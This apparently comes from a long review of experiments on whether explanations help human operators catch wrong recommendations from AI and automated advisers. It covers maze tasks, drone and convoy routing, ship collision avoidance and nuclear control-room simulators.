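Suppose that avoiding a wrong answer is worth 150 seconds of effort to a participant who has learned in practice that the AI is wrong one time in five. Checking a suggestion is then worthwhile only if it takes less than qB, which is 30 seconds. An easy maze takes 10 seconds to solve, so the participant checks every suggestion with or without an explanation. A hard maze takes 90 seconds, so without an explanation the participant accepts the suggestion unchecked. Written directions that take 80 seconds to trace don't change this, but a highlighted route that takes 8 seconds to trace leads the participant to check.

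If the route crosses a wall, the participant still has to find the right exit. This takes 90 seconds and happens one time in five, so it adds 18 seconds on average and brings the total to 26, still below 30. The larger bonus raises B, the value of a right answer in seconds. If B were 500, qB would be 100, and the participant would solve even a hard maze without an explanation.

These times are invented, but the inequality implies that as a real system becomes more reliable, checking it must take less time or effort to remain worthwhile, unless the stakes rise to match. If the AI in the example were wrong one time in 50 instead of one in five, qB would fall from 30 seconds to 3, and the participant would no longer spend 8 seconds checking the highlighted route. The maze experiments did not test this, because none of them compared AIs of different reliability.

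The account is also hard to refute, because Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure the effort of solving and checking independently. Without such a measure, almost any disappointing result can be attributed to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. They had tried the idea before, in two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped both early because there seemed to be no large effect. They attributed this to people being able to skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one. That is plausible, since many participants described skimming or searching, but the researchers still chose the mazes only after the first task had failed to show the effect.

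### Answers that a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A justification that the system invented afterwards is useful if it lets the person check the answer. The exact weights of a large model are faithful, but a person with little time can't use them to check anything.

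The maze is an ideal case because solving one may require trying many paths, most of which lead nowhere, while checking a proposed route only requires following one line and looking for a wall. Everything needed for the check is on the screen. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of problems in computer science for which finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. The climb rates in the imagined conflict warning would work in the same way, because the controller could compare two numbers without recalculating the flight paths.

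Forecasts can't be checked in a similar way. Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and lists age and previous arrests as the factors that weighed most. A judge could catch some errors by checking the defendant's age and arrest record. But no list of factors can show whether the prediction is right, because that depends on what the defendant does later. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The system gives both applications the same recommendation and the same explanation, so it is right about one and wrong about the other.

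Many tasks fall between these extremes, and a small change to the question can affect how easy the answer is to check. If the task were to find the nearest of three exits, one valid route would prove very little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit. Even in an ordinary maze, a line through a wall proves only that the route is bad, because another route might lead to the same exit. The simulated AI never suggested the right exit by an impossible route, so participants could safely reject every suggestion whose line crossed a wall. With a real system, some of those rejections would be mistakes.

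To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, they judge that the explanations did not allow this, and the two together never outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the two together did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

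The split is almost too neat, and Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. They count a study of quiz questions among their five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including Weld, had earlier listed that study as a case where the AI would have done better alone. The pattern is good reason to take the claim seriously, but the claim needs tests in which someone rates the explanations before seeing the results.

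### Possible counterexamples

Some explanations seem to help without letting anyone verify the answer. On the book reviews, highlighted words improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, although a few words can't establish whether a whole review is positive. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less. The results for the example plates in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain, because people caught more errors with them than with lists of ingredients, even though four similar meals don't prove how much fat is in a fifth. Verification may be a matter of degree, as Fok and Weld themselves argue, and a comparison with known cases could be a partial check.

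The most direct challenge comes from *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with advice from an AI. About half also saw which words had influenced the AI most. The AI had got 14 of the biographies wrong, and each participant saw five of these with its advice. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people without AI support agreed on an answer. About 92% chose the same profession for the easiest of the 14, and about 47% for the hardest.

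The highlighted words reduced over-reliance on easy decisions, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have increased over-reliance. This looks like the reverse of the maze result, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the two experiments involved different kinds of difficulty. A hard maze takes more work, but anyone who does the work will find the answer. Hard biographies are no longer than easy ones, but they fit several professions, and rereading them may not settle which is right. Someone who can see that a biography describes a surgeon will recognise that the AI relied on the wrong words, but someone who is unsure of the profession has nothing to compare those words with.

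This fits Fok and Weld's claim, because verification depends on what the person knows as well as on what the screen shows, but it fits the inequality less well. If an easy decision takes little effort to check, people should already be checking it, and Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference there. The most likely fix is to let an explanation change q as well as V. A silly reason would make people suspect that particular advice is wrong, so they would look again. A convincing reason would lead them to check less, which would also explain the results with the beer reviews and the logic questions.

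But an AI's answer can be right even when its reason is bad. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) also studied predictions of people's occupations from biographies. Participants overrode the AI more when the highlighted words were related to gender, and followed it more when the words seemed relevant to the job. The highlights did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones in either case. An AI can use "she" as evidence that someone is a teacher and be right, or use a relevant word like "research" and be wrong. The highlighted "she" is useful to an auditor checking whether the model is biased, but it is little help to someone judging the prediction for one biography.

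### The wider record

People and AI often do worse together than the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies and found an average loss of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone. One would expect this if people need to know a task well to recognise bad advice. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated successor in which AI agents find and read the studies, puts the average loss at 0.35. These averages cover all kinds of assistance, so they show how rarely people can tell which advice to reject, but not whether explanations are at fault.

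A recent experiment on used-car prices, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, comes closer to that question. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable. An AI gave them advice based on the photographs and specifications, and the advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's written reasons. They accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% among those who saw no reasons, and rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. The drop in rejections could easily be chance, but the results are consistent with an improvement of at most about four percentage points.

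Haste is unlikely to explain this, because everyone had to look at each advertisement for at least 20 seconds. The reasons described how the AI had reached its view but, as Mishra and colleagues observe, added no new evidence about the car. In the maze experiments, people could check the AI's advice against the walls, but a buyer who doesn't know what a seven-year-old estate car should cost has nothing similar to check it against.

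Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This had the clearest effect when the two conclusions agreed. People accepted 80.0% of the right advice instead of 70.8%, and rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice instead of 37.5%. Participants took the agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was no more accurate when its two conclusions agreed. Showing participants conflicting conclusions made almost no difference. All four groups scored between 62% and 67%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

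Claims about data are easier to verify because the calculation behind them can be shown. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, using statements about visits to an online shop. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the statements with citations, which were panels listing the steps and results behind each figure. The 30 people in each group rated the accuracy of each statement from −3 to +3. In the first experiment, where every statement was correct, the average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with citations.

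In a second experiment, with 90 new participants, four of the ten statements were wrong. People rated these at 1.63 on average with no explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with citations. Citations had the largest effect, but the panels marked the errors in red, so, like the two-colour route, they depended on a system that had already found the mistake. Participants only rated the statements, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with them.

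The result for code is better evidence, because nothing in the code pointed to the errors. Seeing the code still lowered ratings of wrong statements by 1.6 points, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed. Two of the four errors were easy to find by comparing numbers. One statement, for example, claimed that a figure was "over 2,000 times higher" when the calculation gave 1,844. The other two errors came from a missing step, so readers had to notice something that was not on the screen. One statement, for example, presented a figure as the share of an age group's visits that came from email, but the figure covered visitors of all ages.

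## Uncrewed vehicle control: showing operators how advice was calculated

People who control uncrewed vehicles can have the same difficulty as the readers of that code, because the only sign of a mistake may be something missing from the display. One person may have to supervise several drones or ground robots and accept or reject a program's plans for these vehicles while doing other work. Military researchers have therefore tested in some detail what such a program should show about its reasoning.

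### The three-level model

Much of this research uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Chen's model sets out what information a program should give its operator to support each step. The examples here are invented.

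| Level | What the operator should learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the program is trying to do | Reach the search area quickly by sending vehicle 2 |
| 2 | Why it recommends this | Rain will slow vehicle 1 |
| 3 | What should happen, and how certain that is | Vehicle 2 will probably arrive in 48 minutes |

An operator who knows all this should trust the program to the right degree and keep thinking about the decision. But the model covers only the kinds of information a display should contain and doesn't address how easily someone can find a mistake in that information. If the program has put the rain on the wrong vehicle's path, its reason and its forecast will agree and both be wrong.

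### Routing a convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether showing operators the program's reasoning, the second level, makes them less complacent. It reports two experiments, each with 60 people whose average age was 21. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, such as a bomb or fog, and messages from a commander indicated whether a danger was real or had passed. As the convoy approached a marked area, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It made 18 recommendations over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their commander.

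In each experiment, one group of 20 saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as "Potential IED" (an improvised bomb), and a third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the planned route, and the instructions told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed dangers on both routes, and the reasons were much longer, covering every danger and how RoboLeader had weighed it.

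These percentages are calculated from the published averages:

| | Wrong advice rejected, experiment 1 | Right advice accepted, experiment 1 | Wrong advice rejected, experiment 2 | Right advice accepted, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 46% | 93% | 83% | 69% |
| With a reason | 81% | 91% | 85% | 68% |
| With a reason and its age | 56% | 94% | 75% | 74% |

In the first experiment, participants rejected wrong advice much more often when it came with a reason a few words long, and they accepted right advice about as often as without one. Decisions took about 7.5 seconds with or without the reason. The reason probably helped because it named a fact that participants could check. For example, if RoboLeader's reason was to avoid a bomb and the commander had just reported the area clear, the recommendation was wrong.

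Adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues had predicted that a third piece of information would overload people, but workload ratings did not rise. They concluded that the age was ambiguous, since a four-hour-old report may or may not still be true. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The group that caught the most errors also gave RoboLeader the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. Wright and colleagues took this as a sign that these participants judged the advice more critically.

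In the second experiment, the reasons made no clear difference to error catching. Participants who saw only the recommendation already rejected 83% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the first experiment. The fuller map seems to have helped them catch many more errors, but they also accepted far less of the right advice. Based on the group averages, they were more willing to refuse a detour than in the first experiment (c rose from about −0.8 to 0.2) but hardly better at telling good detours from bad ones (d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.5).

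Later studies of uncrewed vehicles also conflict on errors. Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) found that more transparency helped people use advice more accurately without slowing them down. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that it made people less accurate, as they rejected less of the wrong advice when they saw more of the reasoning.

### Choosing between two vehicles

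Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have studied the question in a long series of experiments that use the same basic task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), which reports an experiment with 131 students and 200 missions, is a good guide to the task.

The student had 25 seconds for each mission and had to consider the weights given to travel time, fuel use and visibility to outsiders, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. The map also had four symbols for conditions such as rain. A symbol mattered only if it lay on a vehicle's path, and the student then had to add its value to that vehicle's figures or subtract it.

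Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 would take 40 minutes, but rain on its path adds 15. Vehicle 2 would take 48 minutes, so it is the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1. The basic display shows only the weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and visibility, which doesn't help the operator catch this error.

The detailed display adds a graph in which vehicle 1 has a bar of 40 and vehicle 2 a bar of 48. A green border and a table beside the weightings both mark vehicle 1's bar as the better one. The missing rain symbol above that bar is the sign of the mistake. On other missions, the symbol was there but the Recommender had added or subtracted the wrong amount.

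On one in ten of the missions where the advice was right, the graph still contained an error, but one too small to change which vehicle was better. The researchers included these missions so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they saw an error, but had to work out whether it mattered.

### More agreement but no more errors caught

Each student did 100 missions with each display. These are the averages:

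| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Agreement bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

One of the paper's tables has the two acceptance rates swapped, but the text and more detailed tables match the order given here.

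All the differences are statistically significant except the one in how often students rejected wrong advice. Out of 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong, the average student accepted three or four more of the right ones with the detailed display, and rejected about 18 of the wrong ones with either display. It is unlikely that rejection really improved and the experiment was too small to detect it. Even if a student's scores with the two displays were unrelated, the 95% interval for the change in rejection would run only from about −4 to +6 percentage points.

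In the practice missions, students working without the Recommender chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the Recommender and the basic display, their overall accuracy works out to 82.5%, so the advice saved time but did not improve accuracy. With the detailed display, accuracy rose to 86.5%.

When the Recommender was wrong, however, students chose the right vehicle on only 72% or 73% of missions, about ten percentage points less than during practice. Those missions may have been harder, since each involved at least one condition that was easy to get wrong. But the wrong advice may also have led some students away from an answer they would have found alone.

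### Stated confidence

About half of the students saw confidence labels, which were accurate. In every 100 missions, the Recommender labeled its advice highly confident 50 times, and five of those recommendations were wrong. It labeled its advice somewhat confident the other 50 times, and 20 of those were wrong.

The labels did not improve overall performance. Students who saw them rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 73% for those who didn't see them. The students who saw the labels did pay attention to them, though, rejecting 74% of the wrong advice that came with lower confidence but only 64% of the wrong advice that came with higher confidence. They also accepted less of the right advice when confidence was lower, and took longer to decide on it. On high-confidence missions, they were right about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting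 every recommendation.

On missions where the advice was labelled low-confidence, students rejected 75% of the wrong advice with the detailed display and 74% with the basic one. Tatasciore had expected the label to lead students to use the detailed display to find the mistake, but there was no sign of this. The label made students more suspicious in general but no better at finding what was wrong.

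Other experiments on stated confidence have had mixed results. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) showed pilots how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft, and they followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some said they did. Bartlett and McCarley tried several ways of expressing an aid's certainty in a task about coloured dots and found no benefit from any.

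Graded alarms, which distinguish a possible problem from a definite one, have helped people who were doing another task at the same time. Showing the system's confidence in its advice may be more useful to a busy operator who can check only some of the advice than to a student with no other task.

### Less time, a better adviser and higher stakes

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave students either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. In the 131-student experiment, correct decisions with the basic display had taken nearly 12 seconds on average, so the shorter limit probably cut many decisions short. The 12-second limit made students less accurate and increased their workload. The detailed display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*,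 the improvement again came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

This is relevant to EASA's view that explaining advice in real time has no benefit when time is very short. Twelve seconds seems to be enough for an explanation to help with decisions overall, if the explanation is a graph that people have practised reading. The evidence that it helps them catch errors is much weaker.

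Operators' use of advice also depends on how often the advice is right. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) compared a Recommender that was right 65% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. Low reliability made students reject more good advice, but a more detailed display eliminated this effect. The extra detail did not stop students from accepting more bad advice when the Recommender was more reliable.

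The 131-student paper adds that, with the less reliable Recommender, detail also helped participants reject wrong advice. Elsewhere it says that rejection did not change in the same experiment, presumably referring to both levels of reliability combined. Either way, detail helped least against errors when errors were rare, as the cost-benefit account of the maze experiments would predict. Few organisations would keep an adviser that was wrong a third of the time, so the result for the more reliable Recommender is more relevant.

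Higher stakes may make people check more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When more money depended on a decision, they used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice. A more detailed display made them use the calculator less and did not make their decisions more accurate.

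Loft and colleagues consider the reduced checking a benefit because people decided faster and were no less accurate. That is reasonable if the display gave them the same information as the calculator. Reduced checking is riskier if the figures they relied on came from the same program that produced the advice, because a mistake in those figures would affect both the advice and people's judgment of it.

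### Letting operators choose, and telling them to check

People who ignore a detailed display when it is always shown might use it better when they ask for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. In part of each experiment, students could choose between the basic and detailed displays on every mission.

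Students chose the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although there was no penalty for doing so. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never used it. Students were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when it was fixed, and in the first experiment they reported a higher workload when they had the choice.

In that experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before they saw the advice. They tended to ask for detail on the missions they found hard, which they rated 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. Asking for help with difficult choices is sensible, but it is a poor way to find errors, because the Recommender can also fail to account for rain on a mission that seems easy.

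Results with the fixed displays were similar to the earlier ones. In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of the right advice with the detailed display and 88% with the basic one. They rejected slightly less of the wrong advice with the detailed display, but this difference could be due to chance, and d′ did not clearly change. Higher stakes had no effect on their accuracy or on how often they asked for detail, which conflicts with the earlier result from Loft and colleagues. Students in the newer experiment spent six seconds studying each mission before the advice appeared, which may have weakened some of the effects.

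Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled the group's experiments on this task, and the results favoured the detailed display on accuracy, decision time, workload and trust. Accuracy here includes accepting correct advice, so the improvement does not imply that people catch more errors.

Telling people to check has not worked either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system told some students to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust in the Recommender was poorly calibrated. They used the advice no more accurately than students who received no reminder, although the detailed display did improve accuracy. This is discouraging for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias, because the reminders came just when the students seemed to need them.

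### Information without advice

A recommendation may discourage people from examining the information that comes with it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of the recommendation and the information separately. Each of 142 students did 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without one, with up to a minute per mission. One group saw no graph, another saw a graph of each vehicle's final scores, and a third saw a graph that also showed how the system had calculated those scores. After each mission, students who had a graph also judged whether its information was accurate.

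Students judged the graph correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant, which supports the idea that advice reduces scrutiny, but a one-point difference doesn't show that the effect matters much in practice. Students also chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations (89% of the time, compared with 85% without) and made correct decisions about a second faster. Removing the advice to make people more careful would probably have made their decisions worse.

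The high scores for judging the graph are more striking, because they show that students could find mistakes in such a display. The system's information was false on roughly a third of the missions. Even if every misjudgement was a failure to notice false information, students must have noticed it more than three-quarters of the time. They had longer to decide than in the earlier experiments, and they knew that they would have to judge the graph and would then learn whether they were right.

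The experiment also found that correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without a graph, 19.9 seconds with a graph of the final scores and 15.7 seconds with a graph of the full calculation. Students were faster with the full calculation than with the final scores alone, probably because they could compare the graph's symbols with the map instead of recalculating each score.

### Why a visible error goes unseen

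In the 131-student experiment, the detailed display contained the evidence needed to reject every wrong recommendation, yet students still accepted more than a quarter of them. One reason may be that a missing symbol doesn't attract attention. To notice that the rain symbol is missing, a student must first find the rain on the map, see that it lies on vehicle 1's path and remember to look for it in the graph. These steps are most of the work of choosing a vehicle unaided, so using the display to check the advice saves little effort.

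The bars, the word "better" and the green border make the Recommender's conclusion easier to understand and agree with. Students decided faster with them and reported less workload. But all three come from the same calculation as the advice. If that calculation leaves out the rain, they will support the wrong vehicle, and a student may mistake them for separate reasons to accept it.

By contrast, the brief reason in the first convoy experiment was a single claim, that there might be a bomb. People could check it against the commander's messages, which were an independent source. In the second experiment, the reasons were long lists with weights and no longer clearly helped, although people were already catching most errors without them.

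Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the missed errors to how little people expect to gain from looking for them. Someone who has seen the Recommender be right on most missions has little reason to search its graph for a missing symbol. This fits the results for the more reliable Recommender, but it is hard to tell from students' choices alone whether they never looked at the symbols or looked and misjudged their effect. Gegoff and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to find out. The display should draw attention to its inputs if students never look at them, or help with the arithmetic if they look and misjudge.

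Automation bias is probably only part of the explanation. Students also chose the wrong vehicle on about 17% of practice missions, when they had no advice to follow. Some of the accepted errors must therefore be ordinary mistakes that being more suspicious of the advice would not have prevented.

### What student participants can show

The students were new to the task, and a wrong choice cost them at most part of a small bonus. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* acknowledges that experts may have different skills and motivation, and that real operators deal with more complex information and several tasks at once. Studies of professionals have generally found that transparency improves performance. An experienced operator might also know which conditions a particular system tends to overlook, which the students could not learn in two hours in a laboratory.

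However, lack of expertise is a weak explanation for the missed errors. The task requires no knowledge of real vehicles, the screen shows everything needed to answer correctly, and the students did well at it alone. The laboratory also made errors easier to catch in some ways. Students got feedback after every mission, and the Recommender was wrong on a quarter of them, whereas real operators may see an error only once in several hundred recommendations. Since students caught fewer errors when the Recommender was more reliable, the 73% may be too optimistic for a system that rarely fails.

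A more serious limitation is that most of the series tested very similar graphs, so the repeated results are good evidence about that design but weaker evidence about explanations in general. Students might catch many more errors with a display that listed the conditions on each vehicle's path, taken from a separate source, beside the conditions the Recommender had used. A missing symbol would then become a visible mismatch between the two lists.

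## Ship bridges and nuclear control rooms: tests with trained operators

Trained operators might catch errors that students miss, because they know how a ship turns or how a reactor behaves and don't rely entirely on the screen. Simulators let researchers test them in conditions close to their real work. But most of these studies have measured how well operators understand a system or how quickly they respond, and very few have tested whether they reject wrong advice.

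### Navigators and self-steering ships

Engineers are developing programs that steer a ship clear of other vessels while a navigator, on board or ashore, supervises and takes over if necessary. Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examined what such a program should show the navigator. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators, developed displays with the help of five, and then ran an experiment with 34.

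The displays show the program's reasoning in layers, one for each stage. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) outlines how this could look on a ship. The display could draw boxes around the objects the program has detected, identify them, mark those that pose a risk of collision, and show the possible routes with the best one highlighted.

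In the experiment, the added layers affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. The University of South-Eastern Norway's thesis summary, *Public defense*, describes the benefit as a better understanding of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. None of the thesis's five research questions concerns whether navigators reject a wrong manoeuvre, and its abstract mentions neither faulty manoeuvres nor decision times. The results are therefore evidence about understanding rather than error catching, and a navigator who understands the program's reasoning could still fail to notice that it had missed a fishing boat.

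Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested similar layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Passivity would be a serious drawback in a supervisor who must step in when the program is wrong.

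### Comparing the proposed route with another

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, came closer to testing whether operators catch errors. They had four experienced officers watch four videos of encounters with other vessels and accept or decline the manoeuvres a program proposed. The display showed the proposed route, the original route and one alternative, such as a turn in the other direction. A short text explained why the program chose its route over each of the other two.

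The program scores every possible route by adding up separate penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the traffic rules and leaving the planned course. It proposes the route with the lowest total. To explain why it chose that route over an alternative, it names the factor on which the proposed route's penalty is lower by the largest amount.

Suppose a larger turn has a collision cost of 4 and a course cost of 6, while a smaller turn has costs of 9 and 3. The totals are 10 and 12, so the program proposes the larger turn. Its collision cost is 5 lower and its course cost is 3 higher, so the text gives the greater distance from the other ship as the reason. The text never mentions a cost on which the alternative is better, so it leaves out the smaller turn's lower course cost.

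Suppose the program has the other ship in the wrong place, and the true collision costs are 9 for the larger turn and 4 for the smaller one, so the totals should be 15 and 7. The explanation would still present the larger turn as safer, because it uses the same wrong position. An officer could discover the mistake by looking at the radar or out of the window, but not by reading the explanation more carefully.

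This could not happen in the videos, because Jose and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were. They also did not score the officers' decisions as right or wrong. The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter with two oncoming vessels. Drawing on their experience, the officers who rejected the proposal wanted to contact the other ships and choose a route that broke one of the traffic rules, an option the program didn't have. The one officer who accepted the program's proposal in that encounter said the comparison had helped with the decision.

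The officers liked the explanations, but their answers suggested that reading them added to their workload. They could pause and rewind the videos, so the study does not show how long the decisions would take at sea. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Three officers would have preferred to choose the alternative themselves. That might also make errors easier to catch, since an officer could compare the proposal with the route they would have taken.

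### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the controls of an entire nuclear plant. In the first two, the automation consisted of local devices, such as controllers that keep a process steady and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The more transparent displays showed each device's activity next to the component it controlled, and separate screens gave further detail. The second experiment added verbal messages.

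In the third experiment, a program carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Extra screens showed which step it was on, any alerts, the actions still to come and what it had already done. Van de Merwe and colleagues give these results for the added information:

| | Local devices (experiments 1 and 2) | Start-up program (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
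| Deviations noticed | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved, such as completing a start-up | More | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, better in experiment 2 | No difference |

In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. However, van de Merwe and colleagues caution that the rating scale may measure confidence rather than awareness.

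The third experiment is more worrying because crews with more information noticed fewer deviations and verified less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not easily follow both the plant and the program, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. The experiments can't show which problem mattered more, since the type of automation and the displays changed together.

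Crews did not accept or reject advice in any of the three experiments. Noticing that a pump has failed is a different task from noticing that a program has recommended the wrong pump. The third result is still relevant, because explanations on a separate screen could distract an operator from the instruments that would show that the recommendation is wrong.

Other laboratory findings have not carried over to this setting either. Pooled results from earlier experiments suggested that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Results from students may therefore be too pessimistic about professionals in some respects, as well as too optimistic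 about transparency.

### Doubts about the three-level model

Skraaning and Jamieson also criticize the three-level transparency model behind much of the research on uncrewed vehicles. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a 2020 report for the US Department of Energy, they and Joe argue that designers apply its levels inconsistently. The same kind of information can appear at different levels, sometimes within a single display, and even designs from the laboratory that created the model are inconsistent with one another. An experiment that compares the second level with the third may therefore show little more than which of two particular screens works better.

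The results do not reliably follow the model's predictions either. Each level adds information to the one before, so performance should improve from level to level, but in the first convoy experiment, adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit of a short reason. There was especially little evidence on situation awareness, the idea at the centre of the model. Of the publications that Skraaning and colleagues examined, three did not measure it, one found small effects for some of the predictions, and another found none. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted experiments to include a control condition with no transparency information.

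Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to treat the model as validated, though they found somewhat stronger evidence for its effects on task performance and trust. The model may still be correct, and it may be a useful checklist for designers, but a company could not cite it as proof that a display helps operators catch errors.

Showing operators too little can be disastrous, as Skraaning and colleagues illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, and left it out of the flight crew manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software in two fatal accidents, and the pilots struggled against a system that gave them no indication of what it was doing. But Skraaning and colleagues also think that revealing all the workings of advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators.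 Some automation works well without any explanation to the user, such as stability control in cars, which saves lives.

### What 17 experiments measured

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 transparency experiments in safety-critical fields, the oldest from 2014. Participants responded to a program's proposals in six experiments, supervised automation and intervened in five, and only watched it in the other six. Nine experiments measured situation awareness. The review found moderately good evidence that transparency speeds up responses, although results were mixed in the experiments with proposals.

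Van de Merwe and colleagues see a benefit for people who respond to proposals. They say that in three of these six experiments, people got better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. But they report the two gains separately for only one of the three. For the other two they report overall accuracy, which can rise just because people accept more proposals. An experiment in which people supervised a small robot also measured correct rejections and found no change.

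Twelve of the 17 experiments tested students or other non-experts, and one did not specify who took part. The review counts the participants in the other four as experts, but two of those experiments tested car drivers. Of the remaining two, one tested nuclear operators and the other tested airline pilots, and only the pilots had recommendations to judge. They acted as ground staff choosing landing sites for diverted aircraft, with a program recommending sites. The pilots checked the recommendations less when the program was more transparent.

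As with the calculator in Loft and colleagues' experiment, checking less is risky mainly if the display repeats the program's mistake. Either way, the review's only experiment with professionals judging proposals does not support the idea that explanations make people check more.

### Newer tests

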